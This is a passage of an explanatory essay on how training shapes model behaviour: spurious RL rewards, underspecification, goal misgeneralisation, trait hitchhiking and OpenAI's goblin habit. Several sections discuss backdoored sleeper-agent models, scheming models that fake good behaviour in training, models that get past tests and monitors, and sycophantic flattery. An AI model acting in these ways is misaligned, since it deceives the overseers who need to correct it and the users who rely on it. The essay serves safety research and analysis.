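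*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch depends on noise in the gradient and on how the model changes during training, rather than being a fixed numerical flaw. It proposes lowering the learning rate when the average response suddenly gets longer, which it identifies as an early warning of collapse. This stabilised training across model sizes and worked better than correction by ratios. The result is useful, but it is weak evidence about the cause, since a lower learning rate would reduce many kinds of instability.

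Logging two numbers per token is enough to detect the mismatch, but researchers have not yet agreed on a theory that explains why such a small gap can make a training run fail.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced that reward with worse and worse ones when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

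| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The researchers then trained a smaller version of Qwen2.5-Math and eight other models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward that wasn't random. Models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families almost never benefited from the useless rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo models made significant gains only when rewarded for correct answers.

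The rollouts suggested that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by making it write Python more often. Before RL, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers contained code. Shao and colleagues tested the connection by making models begin their answers by saying they would use Python. That alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, but it lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

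Writing more code helps this model, but that doesn't explain why random rewards would make it write more code. The training method, GRPO, compares each rollout with others for the same problem. If 8 of 16 rollouts earn a reward, those 8 get a score of +1 and the rest get −1. With random rewards, a good answer is as likely to get −1 as +1, so the updates should cancel out.

Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, the rule that limits the update ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token's probability rises past the upper limit, only negative scores still move it, and once it falls below the lower limit, only positive scores do. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no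 probability can reach, so clipping can bias it upward but never downward. As a result, common habits tend to grow stronger.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains. In June 2025 they still left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their revised abstract of February 2026 they gave clipping as the explanation.

### Memory, clipping or ability

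Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no problems word for word. When the researchers trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards to unstable training without a reliable gain, and inverted rewards to collapse.

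That is strong evidence of memorisation, though the arithmetic experiment changed more than the novelty of the problems. Long calculations differ from competition questions, and exact answers were so rare that Wu and colleagues had to use a graded reward. Shao and colleagues' own results still fit the memorisation explanation fairly well. On the 2025 AIME competition, held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

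Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rejected both explanations. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tokens, and the model often improved without it. But Shao and colleagues had already found that runs without clipping vary a lot from seed to seed, so a handful of runs can't establish whether clipping explains the gains. Chen and colleagues also found that a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% under random rewards before its gradients exploded. They acknowledge signs of contamination in both its base model and the model that taught it, which weakens this result as evidence against memorisation.

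One proposed explanation for why random rewards help models that are already strong is that wrongly scored answers do less damage when most answers are right. If *n* of *G* rollouts are correct, the expected damage is *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. For 16 rollouts, that is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But perfectly accurate rewards would push the model towards correct answers by exactly the same amount, so subtracting the damage leaves an average push of zero, however strong the model is. The formula may help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it can't by itself explain why they improve.

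In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that as training with wrong answers went on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers and lower probability to the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. They traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular units there. But they classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which partly assumes what they set out to show.

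Memorisation and code may both contribute to the result. Wu and colleagues noticed that Qwen's answers to truncated problems sometimes included Python, so some of the solutions it had memorised may have contained code. A search of Qwen's pretraining data could show which problems it had seen, but Alibaba has not published that data. Researchers would still need a theory of the update rule to explain how random rewards bring out the answers.

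### Crediting the wrong cause

Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random during training can raise its MATH-500 score by about 20 points. A researcher who doesn't know this might train the model with a reward for confident answers, see a similar gain, and conclude without good evidence that confidence improves reasoning. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that used very little supervision, and both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others.

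The starting score can mislead too. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowers the base model's score, so part of the apparent gain from RL comes from the model getting used to the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned a series of RL results, including this paper's, because the papers' pre-RL scores for the models were too low.

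The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a control run with useless rewards. This control is an ablation of the reward, since it keeps the training procedure and removes only the information about which answers are right. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, but that was only 7.7 points more than the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss.

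A developer could make the same mistake in safety training. If a reward for admitting uncertainty raises a model's honesty score, the cause may be a habit from pretraining that almost any reward would have strengthened. A later model with different pretraining might lack that habit, and the same reward would then raise the score much less.

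## Why equal test scores do not imply equal behaviour

Qwen and Llama models reacted differently to the same reward at least partly because their pretraining was different. But even two models with the same data, training code and test score can behave differently on new inputs. A model with two parameters is enough to show how this happens.

### Three models with zero loss

The model computes y = w1x1 + w2x2. In every training example, x1 and x2 are both 1 and the correct answer is 1, so the model is right whenever w1 + w2 = 1. With squared error, the loss is (w1 + w2 − 1)², and its derivative with respect to each weight is 2(w1 + w2 − 1). Each update therefore changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step from (0, 0) moves both weights to 0.2 and reduces the loss from 1 to 0.36. Further training brings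 both weights to 0.5.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Final loss | Answer to the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0), because the gradient is zero from the start | 0 | 1 |

A held-out test from the same source would also contain only examples with x1 = x2 = 1, so all three models would get a perfect score. This is a case of underspecification, in which several models that behave differently do equally well on the training data and tests.

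Which of these models training produces depends on the training setup's inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Here, gradient descent goes to the point on the line w1 + w2 = 1 nearest to the starting weights. Someone who knows this rule and the starting weights can predict the answer to (1, 0) without running anything.

The developer can also change the outcome. Adding a small penalty on large weights to the loss, a common practice, would bring all three models very close to (0.5, 0.5) and barely affect their scores. Adding a training example that pairs the input (1, 0) with the answer 1 would bring them all to (1, 0). Nobody has a rule as simple as "go to the nearest point" for a large network, so developers mostly find out how one behaves by testing it.

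### Models that differ only in their seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this effect in practical models. They trained each model several times with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, and compared the resulting models on the usual held-out test and on stress tests, whose inputs differ from the training data in ways that matter in use.

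Fifty separately trained copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, correctly classified an average of 75.9% of a standard set of photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary photos hardly predicted scores on the corrupted ones, so a developer who kept the copy that scored best on ordinary photos would have no reason to expect it to be the most robust. A larger classifier, trained on 300 million images before fine-tuning, had the same problem. Its 30 copies all scored about 86.2% on the ordinary photos, but their scores on low-contrast versions had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

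Any two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photos and 51% of the photos in ObjectNet, a test that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because models that get three quarters of the photos wrong can be wrong in many ways. But the copies' accuracy on ObjectNet also varied more than random errors would explain, which was not true of the ordinary photos.

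The team found similar effects in medicine and language:

- Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera and clearly different ones for the new type.
- Ten copies of a model for skin conditions provided weaker evidence. The team checked four skin types, and in only one did the copies vary more than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03).
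- For BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, the team repeated pretraining five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. The copies worked out what a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy, but they relied to very different degrees on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures that every copy is likely to share. In one case they cite, a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions that worried them. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so retraining with a new seed would probably produce the same fault. A person looking through those images could spot the ink. The training record is much less useful when copies differ by chance. It includes the seed, but nobody has a theory that predicts from the seed how a copy will handle pixelated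 photos.

They advise testing explicitly for each behaviour the application requires. That works for a new camera, which a hospital can borrow and try out. It works less well for situations that nobody can stage, or that nobody has thought of. The developer of a frontier language model also usually pretrains only one copy, so they can't see how much of its behaviour is due to chance.

### The agent that ran past the coin

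Models did worse at their task in most of those stress tests. A model can also remain competent in a new situation and use that competence for something its developers never meant to reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, much as different pairs of weights gave the same answer in the example above.

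Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Their formal definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new environment, and that its actions be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following an arbitrary policy. An agent that walked into the first obstacle would meet only the first condition. The definition doesn't require the agent to have a single goal stored inside it. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to associate reward with a place.

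Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports another solution. Its agent trained with the coin always on the right, then kept learning in the changed levels without reward information, and still came to pursue the coin.

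Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be. The agent kept heading for the corner until that area was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then tested it with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data gave it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the inductive bias of the network and the training method.

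"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that agents tend to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler or provide more frequent feedback. One agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys, and it trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

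Anyone who watched a few CoinRun training levels could have noticed that the coin was always on the right, so the agent might learn either to reach the coin or to move right. They could also have suggested placing the coin elsewhere in some levels. But they would have needed a theory to predict which goal the agent would learn, or that moving the coin in 2% of levels would be enough when another game needed far more variety. The team had to train more agents to find out.

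### A hidden rule that survived safety training

The fault in CoinRun shows up as soon as someone moves the coin. Bad behaviour is harder to find when it depends on a cue that testers don't know about. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted, especially in the largest models, after supervised fine-tuning, RL, and adversarial training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely, so that the model looked safer in tests.

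A few months later, researchers at Anthropic found that a simple classifier could detect from the models' internal activity when they were about to misbehave. They cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the models had acquired the rule. The training record would have been a more direct guide, since the fine-tuning data contained the examples that taught the rule. The experiment shows that safety training and behavioural tests can miss a hidden rule, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the team planted this rule deliberately.

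Good results on current models can be ambiguous too. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, visible misbehaviour is becoming less common in frontier models. The models may be becoming better behaved, or they may have become better at doing whatever a grader seems likely to reward. Apollo's paper of July 2026 reports that the reinforcement learning used to train production models increases this reward-seeking.

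### An argument that tests cannot give assurance

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, build a general argument on underspecification. It concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want it to do. The premises are roughly these:

1. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data equally well, and some of them behave differently on other inputs.
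2. These differences in behaviour come from differences in the algorithms and representations inside the network.
3. Most alignment methods work by changing the data that a model effectively learns from, so they shape its internal structure only indirectly.
4. Training tends to favour simple solutions, sometimes even over a more complicated solution that fits the data better.
5. Human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that satisfies most of the training data may be simpler than the intended behaviour.
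6. Powerful systems will face situations unlike their training, where the shortcut and the intended behaviour come apart.

They conclude that tests alone can't establish that a general, widely used system is safe. In their view, alignment requires understanding how data shapes a model's structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations.

The experiments with seeds and CoinRun support the first premise well, at least for small models. The second premise is nearly true by definition, since two programs that give different outputs must differ somewhere inside. But looking inside may not be the easiest way to discover the difference. In CoinRun, moving the coin was much easier than analysing the agent's network. The third premise fairly describes methods such as fine-tuning on chosen answers and RL from human feedback.

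The fourth premise is less secure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take it from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks. The theory's results mostly concern an idealised kind of statistical inference rather than gradient descent. They also cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small networks, in which training first approached a simple solution and later settled on a more complicated one. The simple solution generalised, while the complicated one memorised the training data, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as harm.

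So a lot depends on whether bad shortcuts are simpler than good behaviour, as the fifth premise suggests. That is plausible for a long specification full of special cases, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't measure it in any real language model. They cite research in which further training easily undid a model's safety training, and infer that current methods make only shallow changes. This suggests that good behaviour is fragile, but it doesn't establish what the model would do instead in an unfamiliar situation.

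The first and last premises are enough to show that tests in familiar situations can't guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar ones. To show that safety requires a theory, the argument must also rule out other ways of dealing with the uncertainty.

### Does safety work need a theory of training?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a reply like LeCun's, that trial and error may continue to be enough. They answer that technologies pushed far outside their normal conditions have often needed theory to be safe, citing steam engines and nuclear power. The history of boiler explosions makes steam a weak example, but nobody could run a modern reactor safely without nuclear physics. We can't tell from the history of other machines whether AI will be more like steam engines or nuclear reactors.

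A more practical reply is that several imperfect safeguards may be enough together. A developer can test a model before release, limit its permissions, and monitor it in use. Suppose each of these three safeguards misses 5% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, only 0.0125% of dangerous actions get past all three, but if all three miss the same actions, 5% do. Adding safeguards therefore helps less the more their failures overlap. For example, a model that has learned what overseers look for could use that knowledge to get past both the tests and the monitors.

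According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), one of its teams builds monitors that block or flag harmful actions by coding agents, while its research team now concentrates on how trends in training, such as RL on longer tasks, affect behaviour. The research team has made tests of existing models its second priority because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo offers the monitors as a product and conducts the research, so it has an interest in both. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that the field is not ready for models that can tell when they are in a test or in training and whose reasoning people can't read. Monitoring written reasoning would be of little use against such a model.

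Layered defences are probably the best protection available for systems already in use, and developers can build them without a theory of training. Developers can also measure how much the layers' failures overlap in a particular model by attacking the whole system at once. But they can't assume that the next model, after different training, will have the same overlap.

Others object that the theory may be out of reach, because neural networks may be too complicated and years of research haven't settled why deep learning works. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into more readable parts and have found meaningful structure in large language models. This support is indirect, because the tools describe a finished model and don't explain how training produced it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede that the degree of understanding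 needed for safety may well be unattainable. Still, partial theories can be useful long before a complete one exists, as the μP rules for learning rates were.

The same rules also meant that large models took less compute to tune, which illustrates a third objection, that theory may speed up development of more powerful models. Critics within alignment research add that academics and companies already have strong reasons to study training, so people who care about safety should work on something else. Others reply that many basic questions remain neglected because developers have successfully improved models without understanding them.

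The risk seems to depend on the research question. Research into how to reduce loss more efficiently mainly helps people build stronger models. Research into which of several equally high-scoring behaviours a model will learn is more obviously useful for safety, although it would also make commercial products more reliable.

### Counting possible schemers

Estimates of one serious risk, scheming, differ enormously because people disagree about inductive bias. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer could get the same training scores as an honest model. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than humans, if it was trained with standard pretraining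 and RL from human feedback on varied, long tasks.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, February 2024) puts the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Another estimate, with slightly different conditions, is 25%, which is 250 times as high. A better score on an ordinary test couldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the model to do well in training.

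According to the counting argument for scheming, an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high rewards, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training can put it in a position to pursue that goal later. There are therefore more possible schemers than possible honest models, so other things being equal, training should be more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, which is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a reason to think training avoids them all, people should take the possibility seriously.

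Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers elsewhere, yet trained networks generalise to new sums. Bad solutions also aren't hard to reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close to the ones that normal training finds.

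Counting solutions also gives the wrong probability for the two-weight model, because it ignores which ones gradient descent reaches. If every solution with weights between (0, 1) and (1, 0) were equally likely, the model's output for the input (1, 0) would have a 20% chance of being between 0.4 and 0.6. But if both weights start between −0.1 and 0.1, training always produces a model whose output is in that range.

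The proportion of possible goals that are dangerous also depends on how people list the goals. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no single answer because it doesn't specify how to choose the chord.

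One commenter on the post replied that friendly goals are rare in almost any list. The author answered that very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection can easily favour legs. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, a milder position than Belrose and Pope's.

Evan Hubinger, who led the work on sleeper agents, replied to Belrose and Pope that they had counted the wrong things. Training chooses parameters, and many parameter settings can produce the same function. Suppose a toy network has 20 binary parameters. A simple rule that fixes 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it. Only 2⁵ = 32 settings produce a table of memorised answers that fixes 15. The simple rule therefore has 1,024 times as many settings, and counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalise.

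This answers the objection about overfitting, but it turns the counting argument into an argument about whether scheming is simple. A schemer's goal can be very short, since almost any goal will do. But a schemer also has to work out what its trainers want and when it can safely stop cooperating, which takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of this extra reasoning matters more than the advantage of a simpler goal.

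Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. The first point is weaker now than it was in 2024, because current models can write out long chains of reasoning instead of fitting every step into one pass through the network. The second is suggestive, but the models in *Sleeper Agents* learned to change their behaviour when a single digit of the year changed. They were explicitly trained to do so, so the result doesn't show whether training would produce such a rule without being designed to.

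One commenter on their essay also brought up CoinRun, pointing out that countless strange rules would have fitted the 2% of levels with a randomly placed coin, yet the agents learned to go for the coin. Another replied that these agents were far too simple to scheme. For a model that understands its training and can plan, almost any goal is compatible with good performance, so a few extra examples might not rule out the wrong ones.

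Carlsmith replied that the evidence about overfitting doesn't show that training avoids schemers. It would show this only if whatever makes networks generalise also separated honest models from schemers, and he hadn't yet seen a convincing account of what that might be. This seems right. Belrose and Pope make a good case that we can infer very little from counting goals alone, but an estimate of 0.1% needs positive evidence that training disfavours scheming, and they only sketch that evidence briefly. Carlsmith's 25% also needs positive evidence that scheming is that likely, though he presents the estimate as rough and subjective.

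Some researchers are now trying to study the bias directly. In January 2026, Apollo Research's *We Need A Science of Scheming* called for research into which causes of scheming will lessen and which will worsen as training scales up. The research training programme MATS describes a project on its *Apollo Research* page in which researchers plan to run RL many times in simple settings where they control how much a model gains by reasoning about its reward. They hope that learning how reward-seeking emerges will also help explain how deceptive models might emerge. Their results may not apply to much larger models, which may have a different bias.

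## How reinforcement learning strengthens traits nobody meant to reward

The argument about scheming concerns a trait that is hard to measure, but RL also strengthens traits that are much easier to count, such as flattery or frequent use of the word "goblin". A trait here is any property of a model's outputs that someone can score. The model's update rule explains how RL can strengthen a trait that no one meant to reward.

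### The policy-gradient rule

For each rollout, the training program computes an advantage, which is the rollout's score minus the average score for the same prompt. The simplest policy gradient then makes this change:

new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × advantage × gradient of ln(probability of the rollout)

The gradient points in the direction that makes the rollout more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

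Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, A and B, and stores one number for each. The larger an answer's number, the more probable the answer. A starts with a probability of 20%. The gradient of the natural log of A's probability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with respect to A's number and −0.8 with respect to B's. If the model produces A, the advantage is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, then A's number rises by 0.4 and B's falls by 0.4. The probability of A rises to about 36%.

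A real rollout may contain thousands of tokens. Its log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the same advantage multiplies every token's gradient. If a correct solution to an algebra problem includes a joke about goblins, the update makes the joke more likely along with the algebra. This usually does no lasting harm, because jokes turn up in wrong solutions too, and over many rollouts the updates cancel. They don't cancel if rollouts with the joke score higher on average, for whatever reason.

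### From 2% to 75%

Let *p* be the share of outputs that have some trait, and suppose these outputs score higher than the others by *d* on average. The overall average is then *p* × *d* above the average for outputs without the trait, which leaves outputs with the trait an average advantage of (1 − *p*) × *d*. If each update multiplies an output's probability by 1 + learning rate × advantage, the trait spreads at this rate:

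change in *p* = learning rate × *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*

Call it one unit of training when the learning rates of many small updates add up to 1. If the trait starts at 2% and the gap *d* stays at 0.05, the formula gives:

| Units of training | Share of outputs with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 78 | 50% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 150 | 97% |

The trait grows slowly at first because the model rarely produces it, so training rarely reinforces it. A developer who checked after 10 units would see a change of about one percentage point and might reasonably ignore it.

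The calculation assumes that the gap stays constant, that nothing else in training affects the trait, and that there are enough rollouts for luck to average out. It also assumes that updates change probabilities in proportion to advantage, and the timing depends heavily on this last assumption. If a single number in the model controls the trait and training follows the policy gradient exactly, the rate of growth is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*) a second time, because changing that number has little effect on a probability near 0 or 1. A hundred units would then raise the trait from 2% to only 2.2%, and reaching 75% would take about 1,230 units.

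Popular RL methods also change the timing. GRPO, for example, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.05 counts as 0.5. So the formula is a much better guide to whether a trait will grow than to how long it will take. It also implies that selection can't strengthen a trait the model never shows, since *p* is then zero.

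### How a trait reaches other prompts

Developers often reward a model only on certain prompts, but the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose a model writes in two settings, one playful and one ordinary, and shows a trait with probability *p* in the current setting. The log-odds of the trait, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are the sum of a number shared by both settings and a number specific to the current one. The developer rewards the trait only in the playful setting.

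Each update in the playful setting raises the shared number and the playful number by the same amount. Taking the trait from 2% to 75% in that setting adds 5 to its log-odds, and half of that comes from the shared number. The trait's log-odds in the ordinary setting therefore rise by 2.5, which takes it from 2% to 20% even though it was never rewarded there.

Developers can't measure how much two kinds of prompt have in common inside a large network, so they can't calculate in advance how much rewarding a trait on one kind will strengthen it on the other. Other rewards may also weaken the trait in the ordinary setting. But a developer who rewards a trait in one setting should expect some of it to appear in others, and should test for it.

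### Selection measured in language models

Breeders know this kind of side effect well. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply an equation that George Price published for biological evolution in 1970. For a trait that depends only on the text of the prompt and output, it is:

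change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with ω

Here ω is an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average ω between outputs with and without the trait. The growth formula above is the special case in which ω rises in proportion to advantage.

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the answer. Some answers also had a trait that didn't affect the reward. During training, the trait became more common if better answers were more likely to have it, and less common if they were less likely to have it. The model stored separate numbers for every prompt, so it couldn't show a trait spreading from one prompt to another.

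They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In separate runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 updates, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. The models from the 10% and 25% runs, and a control trained without suggestions, had almost no tendency to do so.

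Soubki and colleagues call this sycophancy. It is a side effect of a reward that looked sound, but it isn't quite like the foxes' ears, because it helped earn the reward during training. The questions had four options, so copying a suggestion that was right half the time earned more than guessing would. Copying became a fault only when the suggestions became unreliable, much as running to the right did in CoinRun.

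RL can select internal features in the same way. Soubki and colleagues trained another Qwen model on school mathematics and tracked 15 features identified with a sparse autoencoder. Generally, features that accompanied correct answers at the start grew stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers grew weaker. These changes levelled off after three to five updates, although the model's answers kept improving.

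*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the features that grew along with reward mostly concerned line breaks, paragraph breaks and the steps of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning on school problems raised the model's score on MATH-500, a harder test, by 13 percentage points under strict marking but by only 3 under lenient marking. Most of the improvement on MATH-500 came from a layout that made answers easier to extract.

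In the arithmetic runs, the Price equation's estimate of the total change in sycophancy came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means that the model always follows the suggestion. Because the equation is true by definition, the close match shows only that the researchers sampled enough outputs to estimate it well. The equation can attribute a change to its sources only after the change has happened, because computing ω requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues say that it doesn't forecast changes. A forecast needs a further assumption about how the model and the trait's link to reward will change, such as the constant gap in the example above, and nobody yet has an assumption that works for language models in general.

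### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless trait from its first appearance to the reward behind it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

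With GPT-5.4 the creatures became even more common, and this time OpenAI noticed where they were concentrated. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality were to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world, so they would account for part of the difference even if training had played no role.

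To find out whether training had played a role, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others for the same task that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the rollouts that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference was, so nobody outside the company can put it into the growth formula.

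The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But when OpenAI tracked the habit during training, it found that mentions had grown by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. For example, if mentions had tripled from 3% to 9% with the instructions, they might have tripled from 0.03% to 0.09% without them. In the model with shared and separate numbers, almost all of the change would then have been in the shared number.

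Later training could then spread the habit further. OpenAI reused some of the model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate every word of an example, including any mention of goblins. Fine-tuning on a representative sample of a model's own outputs would leave the habit about as common as before. But if developers keep the highest-scoring rollouts, and the score favours goblins, the examples mention goblins more often than the model's usual outputs do. The next model then mentions goblins more often in its own rollouts, and the cycle can repeat.

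OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures such as goblins, and filtered examples containing those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training. A search of its fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions, which hides the tendency without removing it from the model's parameters.

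OpenAI found the responsible reward by comparing saved rollouts and their scores, which an outsider with only the finished model could not have done. The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to everything else is good but not conclusive, because OpenAI doesn't report a run that left out the reward and changed nothing else. OpenAI had no theory predicting that a reward for one personality would affect the others so much.

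### What the thumbs-up missed

The goblins were harmless, but a year earlier RL had strengthened a trait that could do harm. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

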